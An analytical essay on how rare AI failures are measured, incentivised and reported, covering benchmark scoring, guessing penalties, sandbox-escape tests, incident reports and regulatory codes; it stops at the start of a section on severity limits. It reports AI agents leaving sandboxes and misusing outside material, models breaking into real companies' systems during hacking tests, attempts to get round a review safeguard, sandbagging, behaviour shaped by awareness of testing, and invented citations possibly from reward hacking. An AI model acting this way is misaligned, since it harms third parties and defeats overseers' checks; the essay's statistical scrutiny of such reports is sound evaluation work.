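Some rare failures get plenty of attention. Kelly and colleagues began work on Humanity's First Exam by collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which new models made elementary mistakes. They then wrote new questions that were easy to explain and solve, so that a wrong answer would look absurd.

A popular post about an AI mistake shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often, because the person who posted it may have tried once or a hundred times. A model that answers a billion questions a day and makes an absurd mistake on one in a million makes 1,000 such mistakes daily. If the error rate falls tenfold, the model still makes 100 a day, which is more than enough for a few popular posts, so the public may not notice the improvement.

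The AI mistakes that spread online are the ones that strangers recognise at a glance. A miscounted row of coffee mugs is more likely to be shared than a subtle error in a tax calculation, though the tax error could do far more harm.

Publicity about a failure can still lead a developer to build a test that it can repeat on later models. OpenAI based the hacking test on which Sol scored 48% partly on an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests of Opus 5.5.

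### Why uptime is easier to guarantee

Cloud providers already sell a kind of reliability. They typically promise that a service will be available 99.99% of the time each month, and they refund part of the bill if it isn't. That allows about 4.3 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

Customers can check this promise easily. A program that contacts the service once a minute makes 43,200 checks a month. The checks don't require an answer key, because they only test whether the service responds properly. The contract defines what counts as downtime, and the customer can run the checks from the same systems that use the service. Outages also tend to affect many customers at once, which makes them hard to miss or deny.

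Server monitoring doesn't catch a language model's wrong answers, because the server still responds on time and returns no error. Kelly and colleagues therefore exclude server stability from their definition of reliability.

Developers could offer guarantees for answers that customers can check, such as code that must pass a fixed set of tests. In the earlier example, a developer could promise to pay the customer $100 for each failure. This would cost the developer $10,000 a year at a failure rate of 0.01%, but $1,000 at 0.001%. The more reliable developer could therefore offer the guarantee at a lower price, and the customer wouldn't need to verify the failure rate before buying. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the developer would need protection against customers who provoke failures to collect the money.

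### A public ranking for reliability

Developers sometimes publish reliability comparisons that they don't win. Google created Humanity's First Exam, for example, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the exam's main measure, well ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google publicised the exam with a programming contest, which Kelly announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026).

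The exam removes some of the obstacles that the market argument describes. All the models answer the same questions under the same marking rules, and buyers can look up the scores on Kaggle, a Google site for data-science competitions. Google has published 112 of the 544 questions and keeps the rest private, so developers can't simply train their models on the whole test. Buyers still have to trust Google with the private questions and the marking, which a Gemini model does.

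The ranking is too new to show whether customers will pay more for a model that does well on it, and 544 questions are too few to rank models by failure rates as low as 0.1%.

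## Does this difference change what developers work on?

If buyers can check a benchmark score but not a low failure rate, a developer may earn more by improving the score than by reducing rare failures. Whether its researchers neglect those failures depends partly on how the company divides and rewards their work. Even in a company that cares a lot about rare failures, training may do little to reduce them, because the usual methods adjust the model mostly in response to inputs that occur often.

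### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Economists have a standard model of the first problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

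In a simple version with two tasks, the employer can measure only one of them and pays a salary plus a bonus for performance on that task. The worker weighs the bonus against the burden of the effort. If doing more of one task makes extra work on the other more burdensome, the bonus leads the worker to put less effort into the task that the employer can't measure.

Suppose a research team on a flat salary spends 10 days a month on benchmark accuracy and 10 on rare failures. When the company offers a bonus for benchmark gains, the team works a little more in total, with 14 days on accuracy and 8 on rare failures. Each extra day on accuracy has displaced half a day on rare failures. In the model, a bonus is worth paying only if

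B₁ − d × B₂ > 0,

where B₁ is the value to the company of an extra day on accuracy, B₂ is the value of an extra day on rare failures, and d is the number of days displaced, here 0.5. If a day on rare failures is worth three times as much as a day on accuracy, the company gains 4 units of value from the bonus and loses 6.

In the extreme case, where the worker cares only about total effort and not how it is divided, even a tiny bonus moves all the effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract is a flat wage. They suggest this is one reason bonuses are less common than simpler theories predict.

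It's unclear how well this describes AI developers. Work on accuracy and work on rare failures compete for researchers' time and computing power, but progress on one can make the other easier, for example if a model learns to check its own calculations. The tasks are then complements, and the effect reverses. In the example, the same bonus could add 4 days to accuracy and 2 to rare failures. The close correlation between accuracy and reliability among Princeton's agents would fit this, though it could have other explanations.

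A developer also knows more about its models' failures than its customers do, so managers can reward improvements that customers can't see. Another remedy in the paper is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer can do this by giving rare failures to a separate team without benchmark targets. However, managers who answer to customers and investors still have to decide how many people and how much computing power that team gets, and they may favour the work that sells.

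### Training on the average

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are on the training examples. The average is

Σ P(x) × loss(x),

where P(x) is the share of training examples with input x. An input that makes up one in a million examples therefore gets a millionth of the weight. Training can therefore favour a change that helps slightly on common inputs and does much worse on rare ones, just as the average score favoured Model B. A large model may be able to learn both kinds of input without any such conflict, in which case the low weight only means that it learns the rare ones more slowly.

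Some facts appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn them reliably. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text.

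The number of facts that appear only once in a sample of text indicates how many facts the sample missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of those in the next batch of text will probably be new. A model that imitates the sample will also produce birthdays for the people whose birthdays are missing from it, and nearly all of them will be wrong. This result applies before the training that teaches a model to answer questions and indicate when it lacks the information.

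Much of that later training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Common versions compare the answers with each other, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when every answer gets the same score. If a model fails on one answer in 1,000 and gives 16 answers per prompt, all 16 will be free of the failure 98.4% of the time.

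In a million answers, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 100 times, while one that occurs once in 10 million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, training can't correct it directly, but may still make it rarer, because what a model learns from one mistake can carry over to similar ones.

### Training on failures that someone has found

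The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. People or programs search for inputs that produce bad outputs, and the developer adds those inputs to the training data with better responses. If a kind of input makes up one in a million requests but one in 100 training examples, it gets 10,000 times as much weight in training as its share of requests would give it.

Searching for failures and training against them works only for failures that the search can find. Suppose a search method can find 60% of a model's failures, and training removes all of those without affecting the rest. A second search with the same method will find nothing, although the failure rate has fallen by only 60%. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against failures found by another. A developer can partly check for this by keeping one search method out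 of training and using it only for testing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A developer's scoring rules also affect what a model learns. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who optimise for these scores teach their models to guess.

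Their proposed fix is to tell the model that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure loses a full point.

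Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from fixing a model that guesses, in a later version of the work titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results before and after the safeguard. The share of wrong answers is derived from two scores in the paper, one of which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

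| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But all four gave fewer correct answers, so the safeguard would make them score worse in a ranking by accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard raised every model's score. If the rule counted only accuracy, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding an answer.

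These errors are not rare within the test, but many of the questions are about obscure facts that few people ask about. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would penalise a useful fix, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, say that developers use scores to choose data, designs and training methods, though they give no example of scores leading to a wrong decision.

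### Does a different score produce a different model?

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the penalties rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The two studies used different questions as well as different models, so they don't show whether newer models are better at deciding when to decline.

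Mohamadi and colleagues then varied the penalty in training instead of just describing it. They used different penalties for wrong answers to train versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. The last two columns show how many points each version would get on 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Points if errors cost nothing | Points if each error costs 10 |
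|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 88 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed about three quarters of the wrong answers, but the model declined to answer 34% of the questions. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline every question. These results are good evidence that scoring rules can shape behaviour, at least in small models. They don't show how much of the guessing by commercial models comes from their developers' scoring rules, since those developers keep their training methods secret.

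Kalai and colleagues point out that rarity alone doesn't explain why models invent citations, since published works usually appear many times in training data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Across 12 versions, invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after this training. Asking for citations made the problem much worse in the trained versions but not in the original ones.

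The rise in invented sources would make sense if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. A program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed, gave the trained versions' output higher scores 86% of the time. But Naboulsi had predicted before running the tests that the rise would be largest where inventing a source is most tempting, and it wasn't. The trained models may just be better at following instructions, including an instruction to give sources. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible cause, and that proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

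Models show only weak signs of doubt when they guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. On that test, 40% of the answers without a hedge were wrong.

Some scoring methods have begun to change. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% sure. That threshold is far too low for a question about a drug dose. If a wrong answer is acceptable only one time in 1,000, the matching penalty is 999 points. Naboulsi notes that since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has also given zero to attempts at one of its coding tests when it finds that the model cheated.

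Better scoring rules can discourage guessing and cheating that show up in a test, but they don't help with failures too rare to appear there.

### Do developers neglect rare failures?

There is no good direct evidence that this difference changes what developers work on. The clearest evidence would be figures for how much staff time and computing power each developer devotes to rare failures and to benchmark gains, or accounts from staff who wanted to fix a known failure but had to work on benchmarks instead. Developers don't publish those figures, and staff's public statements are mostly about dangerous AI systems and the speed of development, not about everyday errors that occur once in a million answers.

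The indirect evidence is mixed. Princeton's reliability scores have risen more slowly than accuracy, which could be because developers have neglected reliability or because it is harder to improve. OpenAI's work on replaying real conversations and Google's exam of simple questions show that large developers put at least some effort into finding failures that ordinary benchmarks miss.

Developers have also paused training after serious accidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a UK government test. Both companies added tools that can stop an agent automatically. In April,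 before the accidents, Anthropic had also begun moving product engineers to security work, about 150 in all.

These accidents affected developers' priorities even though no one knew how often such failures occur. A single break-in at a well-known company was enough to have this effect. Errors that get no publicity are less likely to do so.

Competition limits how long a company will wait. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers to a rival. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable rules that outsiders could verify.

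In November 2026, Anthropic went further, without a new accident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half of its lead.

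At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe. He thought that delay also had "real commercial consequences".

Critics still think the latest delay is too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international agreement.

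The delay is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but weaker evidence about rare failures in general. Protecting a model from theft doesn't make its answers more reliable, and the announcement includes no target for any failure rate. Alignment work may prevent an agent from attacking a stranger's server but do little to prevent a misplaced decimal point in a medical answer.

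### Customers, liability and insurance

For ordinary errors, pressure is more likely to come from business customers. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, Yaron Schneider argues that companies testing AI agents tend to look only at the agents' successes. Schneider warns that an agent that mishandles a payment can create legal liability for a whole business, and that careless access to medical data can endanger patients and break privacy law. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, which sells software for running agents, and the piece doesn't show that customers have made developers change their priorities.

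Liability could encourage reliability, as the guarantee described earlier would, because a developer that had to pay for its models' failures would save money by making those failures rarer. If the customer has to cover the losses, they affect the developer only if the customer demands a better contract or changes supplier. Neither company will pay for some losses, because the person harmed doesn't notice the error or can't trace it to the model.

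Insurers could turn these occasional losses into a regular cost by charging more to companies that use less reliable models. But they would need to know which models are less reliable, and there is little public evidence that they can price this difference yet.

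## How are rare failure rates reported, and what makes a report usable?

Many of the results in late-2026 announcements and system cards, the long safety reports that developers publish with their models, don't show how often a model fails because they only compare it with an earlier one. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming. That could be true whether GPT-6 Astra fails on 20% of those requests or on 0.002%.

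A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1 in early testing. The share of blocked requests could have fallen from 2% to 0.9%, or from 0.02% to 0.009%. Customers whose legitimate work triggers the filters would want to know the actual rates.

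### The Claude Mythos 5.2 sandbox test

Anthropic has published more detail about how often its agents break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In its tests, Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a password that would help with the task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of one such test with more than 1,800 scenarios. The counts and intervals in the table assume exactly 1,800 independent scenarios.

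| Model | Used material from outside | Approximate count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 36.8% to 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4% to 4.0% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% amounts to only three or four scenarios. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a gap at least that large would appear about 73% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at 95% confidence would require about 120,000 scenarios per model.

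These two figures aren't a good reason to choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5. Comparing the models scenario by scenario, which can be more precise because it cancels out differences in difficulty, wouldn't change that. Even if Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, plus four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 looks clearer, but that assumes the scenarios are independent. Anthropic's newer sandbox test, Siren, builds its scenarios from only 26 weakened sandboxes. If the older test had the same structure, each sandbox would appear in about 69 of its 1,800 scenarios. A correlation of just 0.05 between results in the same sandbox would make those 1,800 scenarios equivalent to about 410 independent ones, and the gap between 5.1% and 3.1% could then easily be due to chance. Comparing the models scenario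 by scenario might recover some of the lost precision, but outsiders would need the individual results to do that.

### One model, several failure rates

Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and separates three kinds of behaviour: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable justification (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Anthropic calls the third misaligned use.

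| Models | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

A critic could therefore correctly report that the newest models leave their sandboxes in up to a third of scenarios, and Anthropic could correctly report that they misbehave in fewer than 2%. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 comes from the older test and counts any use of outside material, so the lower Siren figures are not evidence of improvement.

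The stricter criterion is closer to what most people would call a failure, but it requires more judgement because someone has to decide whether any reasonable reading of the task allowed what the agent did. At rates this low, small errors by the judge matter a lot. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable runs, these false alarms would account for most of a measured rate of 0.6% and almost a third of a rate of 1.6%.

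Rates based on a cut-off score raise a similar problem. The finding that Mythos 5.2 let its awareness of being tested shape its behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts comes from a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. cheema points out that the figure counts only scores of 6 or higher, and that scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the model was aware of being tested but this was not connected to anything it did. The share of transcripts with any sign of awareness could therefore be much higher.

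### What the sandbox figures say about real use

Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so its rates don't estimate how often agents escape in real use. Estimating that would also require knowing how often real tasks resemble the scenarios. If one agent task in 10,000 ran in a sandbox with a similar weakness and something useful on the other side, Mythos 5.2, at its 3.1% rate, would use outside material about three times in a million tasks. If one task in 100 were like that, it would do so about 310 times in a million. These figures leave out escapes through weaknesses unlike any in the test.

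An agent's instructions also strongly affect how often it reaches outside its sandbox. Faisal reports that some instructions gave the agent wide control of its machine, or asked it to search thoroughly and report everything it checked. Removing these instructions cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed it by at most 6 points. Adding a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules cut the rate by 68% to 96%. A company that includes such rules in its agents' instructions should expect fewer escapes than one that tells its agents to do whatever it takes.

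The tested models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so failure rates in real use could be lower. One safeguard, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes using the test to tune auto mode, but repeatedly tuning a safeguard on one set of scenarios can make it look better there than it is elsewhere.

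杨 reports that Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, but thinks training them to respect boundaries may have contributed. If the training exercises closely resembled the test, the fall from 39% to 3.1% may overstate how much the models improved in actual use. Readers could judge this better if the report explained how the test relates to training. OpenAI added that kind of information to its Astra system card six days after publishing it, including which alignment tests it had built after training.

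### A rate from monitoring, and some zeros

Anthropic also reported finding one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at a goal of the model's own.

A failure rate measured on monitored responses is more relevant to daily use than a sandbox test if those responses are typical of what customers receive. Readers need to know where the responses came from, because responses to Anthropic's own engineers, for example, may involve much longer coding tasks than responses to the public. Readers also need to know how many responses were monitored, because "fewer than 0.01%" could mean up to 100 cases in a million responses or up to 100,000 in a billion.

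The same passage says that monitoring "did not find any instances" of several graver behaviours, including overtly malicious actions and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model could). No upper bound accompanies this zero. If Anthropic had monitored a million independent responses with a perfect monitor, the rule of three would put the rate of each behaviour below three in a million. If the monitor caught only 60% of cases, the bound would be

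3/(0.6 × 1,000,000),

or five in a million. The bound would be looser still for sandbagging if a monitor rarely recognises it.

The zero reported for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reports that Astra never tried to get round a safeguard called Auto-Review, compared with a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 5% referred to all the tasks, Sol would have made about 2,700 attempts. But OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol only 73 times in this simulation, so unless most of the attempts counted as minor, the 5% must refer to a much smaller group of tasks.

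If that group had 100 tasks for each model, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%, and a split of five attempts to none could just about be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks each, the bound would be 0.3% and the improvement would be clear. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An upper bound would show readers how high the failure rate could still be, at least in the setting tested.

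Siren also reports zeros, with misaligned use falling to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 when explicit rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses and auto mode were all in place. In 1,700 scenarios, 0.1% is one or two failures, and a model with no failures could still have a true rate of up to about 0.18%. The results therefore don't show that the other five models were safer than Mythos 5 under these conditions.

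### What a usable report contains

These examples suggest seven things that a reader needs to interpret a failure rate.

| The report gives | So that a reader can tell |
|---|---|
| The input distribution and where it came from | Whether the rate applies to their own use |
| The failure criterion | Which behaviour the rate counts |
| The numbers of trials and failures | Whether a difference could be chance |
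| An interval, even for zero failures | How high the true rate could be |
| The judge's measured error rates | How many counted failures are real, and how many the judge missed |
| Severity classes | Whether the failures are minor or grave |
| The exact model version, settings and safeguards | Whether the tested system is the one on sale |

Most of this information fits in a sentence or two. For instance, a developer could write that an agent failed in 56 of 1,800 scenarios, built from 26 sandboxes, which gives a rate of 3.1%. If the developer also reported the results for each sandbox, a reader could calculate an uncertainty interval for the rate that allows for similarities between scenarios from the same sandbox.

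Measuring the judge's errors is more expensive, because people have to recheck a sample of its decisions, including outputs that it passed.

Raw counts are especially useful when a test is small. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. From these counts, but not from "81%" alone, a reader can calculate that the share among similar participants is plausibly between 57% and 93%.

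A report on attacks should also state how many attempts each rate covers. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra, for example, covers 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.6%. Without the number of attempts, a report that gave 8.5% for one model and 0.6% for another could make two equally resistant models look very different.

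Anthropic already uses severity classes for some findings. When an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files, Anthropic rated the incident low severity. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards). Specifying the severity is much more informative than just reporting that no problems were found, but readers still need to know how thorough the search was.

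The model version matters because developers keep changing a model until its release, and sometimes afterwards. The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes an assessment by METR (2026) of how well the model does AI research. METR's observations are of an early snapshot and date from 23 September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A failure rate measured on that snapshot could have been out of date by release.

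The same model can have different failure rates in different products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's filters block, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. A customer who sends many such requests needs a failure rate for the whole service, including the answers from the older models.

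### What the EU code and NIST ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to run evaluations with "internal validity" (the results are sound for the conditions tested) and "external validity" (the results carry over to other conditions). The sandbox figures may well be internally valid, but establishing their external validity would take evidence about real tasks.

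Under the code, developers should also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words instead of numbers. Their reports to the EU's AI Office should include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples can reveal a badly chosen failure criterion, but they are too few to establish a judge's error rate. A judge that was right about all five could still be wrong about 45% of the time.

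In the United States, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It calls for performance assessments "with associated measures of uncertainty", such as an interval around 3.1%, and for formal reporting of the results. The framework covers AI systems of every kind, so it leaves the choice of measure to the organisation doing the test.

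Both documents also ask for incident reporting. NIST's framework says that "incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities". The EU code sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Serious incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
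| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reports should describe the chain of events, the model involved and the likely cause, along with any related near misses. These details help the authorities respond quickly and other developers avoid the same mistake. To work out how often the failure occurs, they also need a count of the times it could have happened.

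### Incidents without a denominator

One confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen, and a good report can show how. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. All four tests came from the same outside partner. These details are more useful for preventing a repeat than any failure rate would be.

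Anthropic also reports how many transcripts it searched, but the implied rate depends on which search a reader uses. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic thought the model might have had internet access. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. The wider search found the same four incidents, or one in 120 million transcripts, and no others as severe.

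The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models' behaviour is the same in both. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the model had internet access by mistake.

The wider search could also have missed incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

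Anthropic believes similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is reasonable given the circumstances of the incidents, but we can't estimate from these transcripts how often the behaviour would occur in tasks that customers set.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a clearer denominator. It reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies only to this exercise, which had internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

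Changes in the number of reported incidents are hard to interpret too. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by the end of July and four by September, but the fourth had happened in January. The total rose because Anthropic searched more transcripts. Incidents can also increase because more people use a model. If use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, the number of incidents still grows fivefold. Waymo's crash figures avoid this problem because the company publishes the miles its cars have driven. An AI developer could similarly publish, for each type of incident, the number of tasks in which it could have occurred.

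## How should fewer rare failures be weighed against more capability?

A company choosing between two versions of an AI system can start by comparing their expected values. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, the company might run a million tasks a month and earn $2 from each success. An upgrade would raise its success rate from 95% to 97%, but also raise the rate of serious failures from 1 to 5 per 100,000 tasks.

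The company would gain 20,000 successes a month, worth $40,000, and its serious failures would rise from 10 to 50. The upgrade pays only if each of the 40 extra failures costs less than $1,000. In general, the break-even cost of a serious failure is

v × (a₂ − a₁)/(r₂ − r₁),

where v is the value of a success, a₁ and a₂ are the old and new success rates, and r₁ and r₂ are the old and new rates of serious failure. The number of tasks cancels out, so the break-even cost is the same for a small company as for a large one.

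### The missing failure rate

Suppose the company tests each version on 10,000 tasks before deciding. It can measure the gain in accuracy to within about half a percentage point, so it learns that the extra successes are worth roughly $29,000 to $51,000 a month.

The company learns very little about serious failures from the test. There is a 55% chance that neither version has one. If neither does, the rule of three implies that both rates could be anywhere up to 30 per 100,000. The upgrade might add no serious failures or nearly 300 a month, and with 300 the break-even cost would be only about $130. The company would need about 300,000 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1 per 100,000 from a rate of 5.

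Without a measured rate, the company can still use its own judgement. If it starts out thinking the upgrade is equally likely to leave the rate at 1 or raise it to 5, then after 10,000 clean tests it should still give the higher rate a 40% chance. It would then expect 16 extra failures a month, which puts the break-even cost at $2,500. If it had started by giving the higher rate only a 10% chance, the break-even cost would be about $14,000, so the decision depends much more on the company's initial opinion than on the test.

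### Where expected value is disputed

The cost of a failure can be as uncertain as its rate. Suppose a serious failure usually costs $500, but one in 10,000 costs $100 million because it corrupts the records of a hospital network. The average cost is then about $10,500. Nearly all of that comes from the $100 million failures, which a company with 50 serious failures a month would have about once every 17 years. If failures ten times rarer cost ten times as much, they would add another $10,000 to the average, and so would failures another ten times rarer and more expensive. So nobody can know the average without knowing the largest possible loss. A company can't lose more than it owns, but the people it harms bear any loss beyond that.

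Irreversible harm raises a different objection to relying on expected value. A company might accept a 1% chance each month of a failure that bankrupts it because the expected profit exceeds the expected loss, but it would then have only about a 55% chance of surviving five years. Defenders of expected value can reply that the cost of bankruptcy should include the company's lost future profits. This works for a company's money, but putting a price on a death is much harder. A simple comparison also leaves out the value of waiting, since a company that delays an upgrade can still release it later with better evidence.

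Expected value also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. In the example, the company earns the $40,000, but a failure might harm a stranger who has never used the system, as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Some people would reject that trade even if the total gain exceeded the total loss. Others would point out that delivery vans also endanger pedestrians who ordered nothing, and that societies accept this as long as drivers follow safety rules and carry insurance. On this view, third parties don't need a veto as long as the risk is limited and they have a way to get compensation.

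The last problem is that many companies use the same model, so their failures can happen together. Fifty failures every month give the same average as 5,000 failures in one month out of 100 and none in the other 99. But a hospital system might easily cope with 50 failures in a month and be overwhelmed by 5,000. An expected-value calculation can account for this if the cost of each failure rises with the number happening at once, but a single break-even figure such as $1,000 leaves out that increase.

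### Limits by severity

Safety regulators often set a maximum failure rate for each level of severity, whatever the benefits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives approximate limits for passenger aircraft.

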